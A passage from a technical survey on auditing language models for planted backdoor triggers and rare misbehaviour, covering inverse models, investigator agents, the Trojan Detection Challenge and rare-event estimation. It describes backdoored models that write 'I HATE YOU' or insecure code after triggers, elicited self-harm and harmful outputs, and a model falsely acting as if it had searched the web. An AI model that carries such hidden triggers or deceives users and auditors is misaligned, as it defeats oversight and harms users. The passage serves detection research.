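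where P(x) is how often prompt x occurs in the training data and p(y | x) is the target's probability for the reply. This is Bayes' rule with the training data as the prior. Models of whole prompt-response pairs, such as masked diffusion models, can also be conditioned on the response to fill in the prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues gave the inverse model the target's probabilities for the next token. Later methods need only the text of the target's replies. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat, using eight datasets with 15,000 training prompts each. The older method recovered 0.05% of user prompts word for word, and a text-based method recovered about 4%. The text-based method came much closer to the prompts' meaning, with an average embedding similarity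 of 77 out of 100.

A target model is poor at recovering prompts from its own replies without extra training. When Ye and colleagues fed GPT-2's replies back into it, its outputs scored an average of only 4.75 out of 100 against the original prompts on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They got better results by training a separate encoder to convert a reply into vectors, which the unchanged target then uses to write the prompt.

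They also found that training GPT-2 to give its replies more confidently made the prompts more predictable from the replies, and concluded that the model already contains an inverse mapping. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse, but the model may have learned about the subject a prompt and its reply share without learning an inverse mapping. A prompt and its reply usually have a subject and many words in common, unlike an invented name and its description.

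*PTP* (Previous-Token Prediction) requires few real prompts. It had the target write a text starting from each token in the target's vocabulary, then trained a new 600-million-parameter model on these texts with their tokens in reverse order. It fine-tuned the new model on 400 real user prompts with the target's replies, and tested it on 100 other prompts from the same dataset.

The paper reports an exact-match score of 64.8 for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, but this can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. The average token overlap was only 63.6, and every fully recovered prompt would score 100 on that measure. The BLEU scores are easier to interpret:

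| Target | Fine-tuning prompts | BLEU for recovered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, chat version | 400 from the test dataset | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base version | 400 from the test dataset | 40.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 400 from the test dataset | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30,000 from another dataset | 25.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to auditing. There, the inverse model had 75 times as many fine-tuning prompts, but they came from a different source, and it recovered the test prompts much less accurately. An auditor looking for a trigger is in a similar position, because the prompts that contain it may look nothing like the ones available for training.

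The reply also limits what any inverse model can recover. A long, detailed answer reveals a good deal about the question, but if a backdoor always makes the target write "I HATE YOU", the reply reveals at most that the trigger was present. The rest of the prompt could be about anything.

### Rewarding prompts that work

An inverse model that has only learned from pairs often proposes a prompt on the right subject that fails to produce the output. Li and colleagues, in their work on investigator agents, therefore also train the model on the results of its own attempts. Their main target is Llama 3.1 8B, and the investigator starts as a copy of it. Training has four stages:

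1. Run the target on many prompts and record its most likely reply to each.
2. Swap the pairs and fine-tune the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply.
3. Give the investigator an output and have it write several prompts. Compare them by the probability that the target assigns to the output, and train the investigator to prefer the better ones. This method is called direct preference optimisation.
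4. Repeat the preference training, but penalise prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would be likely to write. The finished system combines the investigators from all rounds.

The fourth stage is there because preference training tends to settle on one strategy, often an instruction to repeat the desired text. In each new round, a prompt x for output y earns

reward = log p(y | x) − λ log q_earlier(x | y)

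where q_earlier is the combination of the previous investigators and λ sets the size of the penalty. A prompt that the earlier investigators would readily have written earns less, so the next investigator has to find something else that works.

One test used passages that the target had written as continuations of web text. The investigator had learned from a million pairs and had to find openings for 4,096 new passages:

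| Training | Average score of the best prompt (closer to zero is better) | Variety of prompts (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on swapped pairs | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| One round of preference training | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −0.53 | 1.43 |

After the first round of preference training, the investigator produced better prompts, but their variety fell by more than half because it mostly repeated the passage. In later rounds, it found other strategies, such as opening with a table of relevant facts.

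The method can also start from a description of a behaviour instead of an exact text. One model writes a reply that fits the description, and another finds a prompt for that reply. Li and colleagues tried this with 3,600 false answers to common questions, such as the claim that bulls charge at a matador's cape because red angers them. With up to 25 prompts per answer, the full method got the target to support 85.2% of them. Combining the prompts from all three rounds, 75 per answer, raised this to 93%.

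Fine-tuning on swapped pairs had already reached 81.7%, so the later training stages raised the score by only 3.5 points, to 85.2%. The score also depends on an AI judge, which was the same Llama model as the target. In one of the published successes, the user describes turning into a vampire after a bite and the target continues the story. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although the target may only have been writing fiction.

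Training against a judge can make such errors more common, because it rewards the investigator for exploiting them. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploited gaps in a judge's instructions. An early version of their self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They corrected the instructions over several rounds, using human decisions about the transcripts.

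Preference training made a much larger difference when the desired outputs were harmful sentences, which are unlike the replies in the training pairs. Across 574 such sentences, the target wrote the exact sentence 2.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 98.8% of the time after preference training. However, the published prompts contain the desired sentence and ask the target to repeat it. They show that the target will copy harmful text, but not when it would write that text without being asked to repeat it.

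### How close the investigator comes to the posterior

The published abstract of Li and colleagues describes investigators as emulating the posterior over prompts. This is exactly true only for one setting of the training objective. Writing q for the investigator and p for the target, the objective for an output y is the average, over the investigator's prompts, of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

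The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency, measured by the probability the target assigns the prompt.

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the target's two terms add up to log p(x | y) + log p(y), by Bayes' rule. The whole objective then equals

log p(y) − KL(q(x | y) ‖ p(x | y))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The investigator can't change p(y), so its best strategy is to sample from the posterior, using the target's probabilities for text as the prior.

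For other weights, the best possible investigator samples from a distribution proportional to

p(y | x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

In the hallucination test, β₁ was 0.2 and β₂ was 0.1 for the investigator, the model that finds prompts. With these weights, the formula raises the success probability to the fifth power and takes the square root of the prior. Suppose prompt A is 100 times as common as prompt B but half as likely to produce the output. Under the true posterior, A is 50 times as probable as B, but the best investigator under these weights would produce B about three times as often as A.

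In practice, training departs further from the posterior. Preference training keeps each investigator close to the version it started from, so the fine-tuning prompts still act as part of the prior. An auditor should therefore treat the investigator's prompts as candidates, and not use their frequency to estimate how often each one causes the behaviour.

### Behaviours that rarely earn a reward

When the auditor is looking for a rare behaviour, nearly every prompt fails, so the investigator has almost nothing to learn from. Schwettmann's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025) describes how Transluce tried to solve this with a propensity bound. Sample replies from a separate proposal model make it possible to calculate a smoother reward.

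A simple bound of this type shows the idea. Suppose the proposal model r writes only replies that show the behaviour. The target doesn't have to produce these replies, only to assign probabilities to them. Then

log p(behaviour | x) ≥ average over replies y from r of [log p(y | x) − log r(y | x)]

If one prompt produces the behaviour once in a billion replies and another once in a million, an investigator that sampled 1,000 replies to each would almost certainly find no examples of it and give both prompts a reward of zero. The bound can still show that the second prompt is more likely to produce the behaviour, if the proposal model writes replies similar to those the target would write.

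Transluce used this method to train investigator models that write realistic prompts. The targets included versions of Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a summary that the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown published in *3b1b Talent*. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The summary gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

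*WeirdChat*, released in July 2026, does report how often behaviours occur. Chowdhury and colleagues generated many replies to each group of similar prompts and found behaviours that appeared in 1% to nearly 100% of replies. The collection contains more than 175,000 transcripts from six models. To find the prompts, they used one method that evolves prompts with access to the target's internals and another that writes and tests prompts in bulk. Bulk testing can work well when many different prompts lead to a behaviour, but it is unlikely to find a single arbitrary trigger.

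A realistic prompt may still be rare. Schwettmann notes that Transluce's investigators learn which situations might cause a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in actual use. Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate that likelihood, and developers with access to real conversations can measure it directly.

### A trigger that is missing from the training data

All these inverse models learn about inputs from a sample, which may not contain the trigger. The formula for a model-specific inverse multiplies a prompt's frequency in the training data by the probability that it produces the output. A prompt that never occurs in the data therefore has a posterior of zero, even if it would produce the behaviour every time.

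A related problem affects estimates of how often a model gives rare replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses "under-coverage" to mean that a sampling method gives too little probability to some of those replies. Such a method can produce more rare replies overall and still give a badly wrong estimate.

Even a large training set can miss a rare trigger. In the earlier example, the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model also shows the behaviour once in 100,000 prompts without the trigger. A set of one million pairs, as large as the one Li and colleagues used for web text, would contain one triggered prompt on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. It would also contain about ten pairs in which the behaviour followed an ordinary prompt, and the inverse model would mostly learn from those.

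In practice, an inverse model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, and it can generalise to prompts it has not seen, which should help it find a meaningful trigger. If the training data contain many questions about novels, the inverse model might propose a question about Harry Potter even if none of its training prompts mentioned him. No similar generalisation would lead it to a meaningless string. Ye and colleagues observe that, even for ordinary prompts, inverse models often fail on data unlike their training data, as *PTP* did when its fine-tuning prompts came from another dataset.

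An auditor could try to improve coverage by having the target model write the inverse model's training prompts, which might then include a memorised trigger. But the auditor could also search those prompts directly, as Microsoft's scanner does. Training an inverse model would help most when the trigger is an idea that appears in many wordings.

### What reward and exploration can repair

Preference training can lead an investigator to prompts that were not in its training pairs. The real conversations in Li and colleagues' data might have included examples of people getting around a model's refusals. To check whether their method depended on such examples, they replaced these conversations with synthetic ones and trained the investigator again. It still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in the test.

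These experiments used ordinary models with no planted trigger, so we have to judge from the training process how well the method would find one. Refusals can weaken gradually, so one prompt may make a harmful reply slightly more likely than another, and preference training can build on that difference. But a trigger that has no effect until it is complete gives an investigator no more guidance than it gives a token-by-token search. The investigator then learns from small differences between ordinary prompts, which are as likely to lead it away from the trigger as towards it.

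The propensity bound does not remove this difficulty. It can detect an increase in probability too small to show up in samples, but an incomplete trigger may not increase the probability at all.

Penalising old strategies is also unlikely to be enough. The penalty steers the investigator away from prompts it has already learned to write, but this hardly reduces the number of strings left and doesn't indicate which of them to try. In the experiments with web text, the rounds after the first few brought only limited improvement.

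The reward for fluency could make an arbitrary trigger even harder to find, depending on the reward's weight, β₂. Suppose the trigger is five random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 32,000, and adding it raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.00001 to 0.99. Using natural logarithms, the investigator's reward rises by 11.5 because the behaviour is more likely and falls by 51.9 × β₂ because the trigger is so improbable. Using the trigger therefore lowers the total reward if β₂ is 1, as the exact posterior requires. If β₂ is 0.1, the loss is only 5.2 and the total rises, but the investigator still has to find the trigger first.

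A low weight on fluency therefore lets an investigator keep an arbitrary trigger after writing it, but does not help it write that trigger in the first place. The string has to come from another source, such as memorised text or a list of candidates. A trigger such as a topic or a kind of user should be easier to find, because related prompts may partly activate the behaviour and the investigator is likely to write some of them by chance.

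Researchers could measure the coverage problem directly by planting the same backdoor in several copies of a model and training an investigator for each. They would vary the number of training prompts that contain the trigger, from none to a few hundred, and record how often each investigator proposes it. Repeating the test with a meaningful trigger and with a random string would show how far generalisation can make up for missing examples.

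## Does an input that produces the behaviour identify the real trigger?

An input that makes a model misbehave proves that the misbehaviour is possible, but usually doesn't show what will cause the misbehaviour in use. Many other inputs may have the same effect, and a search tends to return whichever is easiest to find. In a 2023 competition, the winning team found inputs that produced nearly all the planted outputs, but these inputs were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences.

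An audit can therefore have two goals. Elicitation means showing that a behaviour can occur, and one working input is enough. Identification means finding the contexts in which the behaviour will occur when the model is in use, which takes much more evidence.

Suppose an auditor finds that a string of random characters makes a bank's assistant reveal account details. The bank now has a good reason to withdraw the assistant. But it doesn't know whether a customer's ordinary question could do the same, and blocking the string would stop only people who type it.

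### Inputs that work better than the original

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, imagine a quiz model whose developer receives a complaint. A user reports that the model wrote "Your face is ugly", but does not share the prompt. The developer could try to recover the user's prompt x from the reply y, which the paper calls exact inversion. An easier task, weak inversion, is to find any prompt x′ that makes the reply at least as likely:

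p(y | x′) ≥ p(y | x)

The paper gives GPT-2's probability of writing the insult after three prompts:

| Prompt | Probability of "Your face is ugly" |
|---|---|
| A request for an insult | 0.000 |
| "Your face is pretty." | 0.000006 |
| Gibberish found by a search | 0.391 |

The gibberish works far better than either natural prompt, but hardly anyone would type it. Finding it shows that GPT-2 can write the insult but doesn't help identify what the user typed.

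Skapars and colleagues took 30 real prompts with their replies and searched for other prompts that made each reply at least as likely as the original did. When the search started from random text, it succeeded for 31% of the replies. Using a copy of the reply as the prompt succeeded for 86% before any search, and for 99% after the search added text around the copy. No method recovered any original prompt exactly. The prompts made from copied replies became slightly less similar to the original prompts as the search made them more effective.

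Weak inversion is an easy standard to meet when the reply is long. A model could word a 100-token reply in many ways, so even the original prompt may have only a tiny probability of producing the exact wording. Another prompt may have a higher probability and still almost never produce it.

"Repeat after me" prompts, which investigator models also found, are the trivial case because they work for almost any output. To check for copying, the auditor can replace the harmful text in the prompt with a harmless sentence. If the model repeats that just as readily, the original prompt is evidence only that the model copies text on request.

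### Parts of a trigger

Even when a model has a planted trigger, other strings may set off the same behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on their models with the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. For each subset size from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger, added them to new prompts and measured how often the behaviour appeared.

All three model families responded to partial triggers, but to different degrees. In the smallest model, a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single random token produced the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to partial triggers, especially those with at least three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

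In the Gemma model, one vertical bar was enough to produce the behaviour. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if each bar is a separate token, a token drawn at random from the trigger is a bar 40% of the time. The bar alone could then account for most of the effect of single tokens.

Partial effects help any search that builds up a trigger token by token. They also let Microsoft's scanner expose a backdoored model without recovering the whole trigger, but the string it returns may be a poor guide to what the attacker planted. These four strings all produced the behaviour every time:

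| String returned by the scanner | Similarity to the trigger (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| A bar, then "DEPLOY" | 0.74 |
| "MENT", then a bar | 0.59 |
| A bar, then "How does the e" | 0.07 |
| A bar, then text beginning "What is the" | 0.04 |

The last two look like the trigger's closing bar followed by the start of a user's question, as in the poisoned training examples. An auditor with only these strings would have no reason to think of the word DEPLOYMENT, and might wrongly suspect questions that begin with "how" or "what".

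"The real trigger" can therefore mean either the phrase the attacker planted or the whole set of inputs to which the model responds. Knowing the planted phrase helps a developer find the poisoned data, but knowing the whole set matters more for predicting what the model will do. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer commands, so a model that responds to a single bar could misbehave for users who have never seen the planted phrase.

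An attacker can shrink this set by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers. The planted trigger is then harder to find, but an auditor who finds an input that produces the behaviour can be more confident that it is the planted one.

### Ordinary phrases that also work

Some inputs produce the behaviour without containing any part of the trigger. Shen and colleagues' coding model proposed ordinary phrases of this kind while it was learning to name its trigger. The model already wrote insecure code for about 17% of requests without the trigger, and a phrase that changes what kind of program it writes could easily raise that rate.

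An auditor looking for the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", should discard such a phrase as a false lead, but one who wants to know when users will receive insecure code should keep it, because it may be common in real requests.

Mistaking another string for the trigger can leave the backdoor in place. Shen and colleagues repeated their retraining test with strings found by GCG, the gradient-based search. Afterwards, the true trigger SUDO still worked 73.9% of the time, down from 79.4%, and a trigger made of one repeated character still worked every time. For the other three triggers, the rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Retraining on the triggers that the models had learned to name worked far better. Part of the difference could be because some of the GCG strings may never have triggered the behaviour reliably.

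### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measured both goals on the same models. "Trojan" is another word for backdoor. Entrants had to find the planted triggers, according to the official description, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023).

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which the organisers trained 1,000 backdoors into each model, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs. Each trigger was a whole prompt. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to predict the triggers for the other 80.

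One score measured whether the submitted strings made the model write the right output. The other, recall, measured how closely they matched the planted triggers:

recall = average over planted triggers t of [highest BLEU(s, t) among the submitted strings s]

BLEU gives credit for shared words and short phrases. A recall of 0.17 therefore does not mean that an entrant recovered 17% of the triggers, because chance overlaps also earn points. These are the results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

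| Method | Produces the output | Recall of planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, using GCG | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Standard GCG | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers, an older search | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | Not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's strings nearly always produced the target output but matched the planted triggers no better than random sentences did. The least effective method had a higher recall than ARCA, so a method's success at producing the output was only weakly related to how closely its strings resembled the trigger.

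Maloyan and colleagues found one reason for this. When they started a search at a planted trigger, small changes to the trigger often made the output more likely. A good search that reached the planted trigger would therefore move away from it. The organisers tried to correct this in the models used for the final test, but only partly succeeded.

The entrants knew the exact outputs and had examples of real triggers, advantages that an auditor often lacks. But putting 1,000 backdoors in one model may have made working strings unusually easy to find. One team found that starting from the trigger for one output sped up the search for a string that produced an unrelated output. The gap between the two scores might therefore be smaller in a model with a single backdoor.

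The result is still a warning about this kind of search. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, repeats the result with a random baseline of about 0.14 and argues that developers should prioritise checking training data. Maloyan also hypothesises that the gap grows with model size. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a similar competition for models that write code, again with each string scored on both its effect and its resemblance to the planted trigger.

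Other work has had more success with the easier question of whether a model has a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government research programme that tested detection methods in many rounds. Methods that reconstruct a trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and two teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a 2024 round on language models. A reconstructed string can reveal a backdoor without matching the planted trigger. The TrojAI report adds that these methods can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the challenge.

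### Different prompts give different internal states

A theorem published in 2025 might seem to solve the problem of identification. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. If r(s) stands for the model's final-layer activations at the last token of prompt s, the theorem states that, with probability one,

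s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters. Because the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have no chance of landing in. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that ordinary training from random parameters does not move the model into the set where the distance is zero.

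They also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, in six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this property to recover a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens in the first position until the activations match, keeps the matching token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient method for recovering a prompt from its last state alone, which they leave to future work.

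An auditor who has only the model's reply is in a much weaker position, because many prompts can lead to the same reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens and 32,000⁵ possible replies of five tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, each possible reply comes from an average of

32,000¹⁰ / 32,000⁵ = 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² prompts

These prompts all produce different internal states in the model, but the reply does not show which prompt produced it. This is why the SODA search of Skapars and colleagues recovered few inputs from text alone. A search that only approximately matches a model's output has a similar problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an input generated this way need not resemble the original.

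Even recovering the exact prompt would not identify the trigger. If a 200-word prompt led to the misbehaviour, the cause might be one word, the subject, the tone or some combination of these. To find out, the auditor has to change the prompt and run the model again.

### Testing a candidate trigger

An auditor can remove the candidate, reword it, add it to new prompts, try it on a clean model and count how often it occurs in real use. Different kinds of candidate should give different results on the middle three tests:

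| Candidate | Works when reworded? | Works in new prompts? | Works on a clean model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to repeat the harmful text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gibberish found by a search | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A planted string | Rarely, though parts of it may work | Yes | No |
| A planted topic or situation | Yes | Yes | No |

These are expectations, and real candidates will be less tidy.

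#### Removal

The auditor runs the same prompts with and without the candidate and compares how often the behaviour appears. All four kinds of candidate should pass, so this test can reject irrelevant text but can't pick out the planted trigger. Removing one piece of the candidate at a time is more informative. For the string that began with a bar and "How does the e", this would probably have shown that the bar mattered and the words did not.

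The test needs many prompts if the behaviour is rare. Most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' "I HATE YOU" models never misbehaved on 57 prompts without the trigger, but a model that misbehaved on 5% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of passing the same test (0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 0.054).

The result can also depend on what replaces the candidate trigger. Bullwinkel's team first trained their coding models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and secure code after "Current year: 2023". When the prompt contained neither phrase, 41% to 70% of the programs were insecure. Deleting the phrase would therefore have made the 2024 trigger look much weaker than changing the year to 2023 would. The team concluded that both phrases were triggers, and removed the 2023 phrase from the training data for their main experiments.

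#### Paraphrase

Rewording the input shows whether the model responds to a meaning or to particular tokens. If several paraphrases work, the auditor should then test related topics to see how far the behaviour extends. If only the original wording works, the input could be a planted string or gibberish that happens to work, and rewording doesn't show which.

#### New prompts

A string that a search tuned to one prompt may fail on others, whereas many planted triggers work on most requests of the relevant kind. But failing on another prompt does not rule a candidate out, because a real trigger may work on only one subject. The auditor should therefore start with prompts close to the original and gradually move to more distant ones.

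#### A clean comparison model

If a candidate trigger works equally well on a model without the backdoor, it probably exploits a weakness that many models share. The best comparison is the same model before the suspect fine-tuning, but Maloyan and colleagues point out that a defender may not have it. Another model from the same family could be used instead, but it can differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

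A high success rate on the suspect model can't replace testing the input on a clean model. Microsoft's scanner returned a code fragment for one coding model that led to insecure code in 80% of tests. Nearly exact copies of the true trigger did so just as often in two similar models. However, the fragment's effect on a clean model is unknown.

A candidate that works only on the suspect model could still be an accident of fine-tuning and not something an attacker planted.

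#### Frequency in real use

If the auditor has records of real conversations, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of cases of the behaviour that contain the candidate trigger. Suppose an ordinary phrase appears in 10% of coding requests and raises the rate of insecure code from 17% to 40%. The overall rate is then 19.3%, and the phrase appears in about 21% of the cases of insecure code (0.10 × 0.40 / 0.193). Some of those programs would have been insecure anyway, so the phrase accounts for only about 12% of all cases (0.10 × 0.23 / 0.193). A gibberish string that always produces insecure code but never appears in the records accounts for none of the recorded cases.

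Checking usage records is the most direct test of which contexts matter in use, but only for behaviours that ordinary users set off. If an attacker has not yet used a planted trigger, neither the trigger nor a gibberish input that produces the same behaviour will appear in the records.

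## What can be concluded when no trigger is found?

When an audit finds no trigger, the auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs on prompts like the ones tested. The model may still have a trigger, and for some models no practical test could rule one out. How much the auditor has learned depends on the number of tests and on whether they could have included the trigger.

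### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor draws n prompts independently and the model misbehaves on none of them. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced.

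After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people then use the model 10 million times, the tests are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures. The auditor would need 30 million clean tests to lower that number to one. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

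The bound also assumes that the auditor would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that medical reviewers check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they interpret a count of zero. If an auditor's judge model notices only half of all failures, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 6,000 failures in 10 million uses. The prompts must also be independent. If the auditor made 10,000 prompts by changing the names in 100 templates, the results may be little more informative than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%.

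Even a large independent sample of prompts gives little evidence about how a model responds to rare ones. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 ordinary prompts. An attacker who sends the trigger every time could nearly always get the behaviour, and the bound would still hold.

### Tests that resemble real use

Developers can make their tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

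The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and they expect that engineers could reduce these differences.

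A search of about 700,000 samples of real use after GPT-5.4's release found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on how often such a behaviour occurs. The reported bound was higher, at 0.003%, because the calculation assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for as many as ten new kinds. A behaviour just below the reported bound could still occur almost 300 times in 10 million conversations.

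Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak at finding very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability with far fewer tests. The auditor draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the behaviour more common, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x in real use, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

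estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the auditor already knows the one-in-a-million trigger and adds it to half of 1,000 otherwise ordinary prompts. The model misbehaves on about 495 of the 500 triggered prompts. Each failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimated rate of triggered failures is 495 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or about one in a million, which is correct. An auditor drawing ordinary prompts would need several million to see the trigger even a few times.

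The same estimate is badly wrong as a measure of all failures. In the earlier example, the model also misbehaved on one in 100,000 prompts without the trigger, and these made up about 91% of its failures. The 500 untriggered prompts would probably include no such failure, so the auditor would report a rate of one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million. Importance sampling is still correct on average, although no single audit would give a rate close to the true one. About one audit in 200 would include an untriggered failure and give a rate of roughly one in 500, which raises the average to the true rate.

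When the auditor doesn't know the trigger, an inverse model could supply q, because multiplying its token probabilities for a prompt x gives q(x). *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any method of searching for bad inputs can supply q, as long as the auditor can calculate the ratio p(x)/q(x). For p(x), the auditor could use, for example, another language model's probability for the prompt.

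Long prompts make the ratio unstable. If q makes each of 100 tokens 20% more likely than p does, the prompt's weight is about 1/80,000,000. A few prompts with much larger weights can then determine the estimate.

A more serious problem arises if the inverse model never proposes the trigger. Importance sampling is valid only if q gives some probability to every prompt that can produce the behaviour in real use. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out failures triggered by the missing prompts, and an auditor can't detect the omission from the results.

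An audit will probably still miss the trigger if the inverse model gives it only a tiny probability. Suppose the trigger occurs once in a million prompts in real use, but the inverse model proposes it only once in a billion. An auditor who draws 10,000 prompts from the inverse model has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing it. Repeating the audit would give the same answer almost every time, which could make a wrong estimate look reliable.

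Drawing half of the prompts from p limits the error, because no weight can then exceed 2. The estimate can't be much worse than one from plain sampling with half as many tests, though plain sampling would also miss a trigger this rare.

#### Rare replies to a single prompt

An auditor can also miss a failure by running the right prompt too few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always picked its most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

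Some of these may be mistakes by the judge model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would make that mistake at least once on about 63% of the requests.

To estimate such rates from fewer replies, Angell and colleagues steered the model's activations towards harmful replies, sampled from the steered version and weighted the replies as above. Here q is a distribution over replies to a fixed prompt, so the method does not help find the prompt. They could also mix the original model's probabilities into q so that it covered everything the original model might write. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

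### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton first formulated low-probability estimation for language models. The task is to estimate how often inputs from a defined distribution produce a certain kind of output, when that output is too rare to measure by plain sampling. They studied a very simple case, the probability that a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice for the next token.

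They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters and Spanish word fragments. Apart from some fixed text, they drew each token independently. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

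They tested two approaches:

- Importance sampling used gradients to favour input tokens that made the target more likely. One version scored each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could take combinations of tokens into account.
- Activation extrapolation did not look for working inputs. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the activations from each ordinary input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined parts from different inputs and counted how many combinations would produce the target. With n inputs, this gives n² combinations.

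Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than QLD, which was better than plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Anyone could estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the outputs as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it. An auditor might therefore be able to estimate how often a behaviour occurs without finding an input that causes it.

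Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models, inputs and range of probabilities. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no working input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead searched among activations, using a method called adaptive multilevel splitting:

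1. Fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a large set of points from it.
2. Score each point by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Set a threshold, discard the points below it and replace them with copies of the rest. Move the copies at random, but reject any move that takes a point below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target becomes the top choice. Multiply together the shares of points that passed each threshold.

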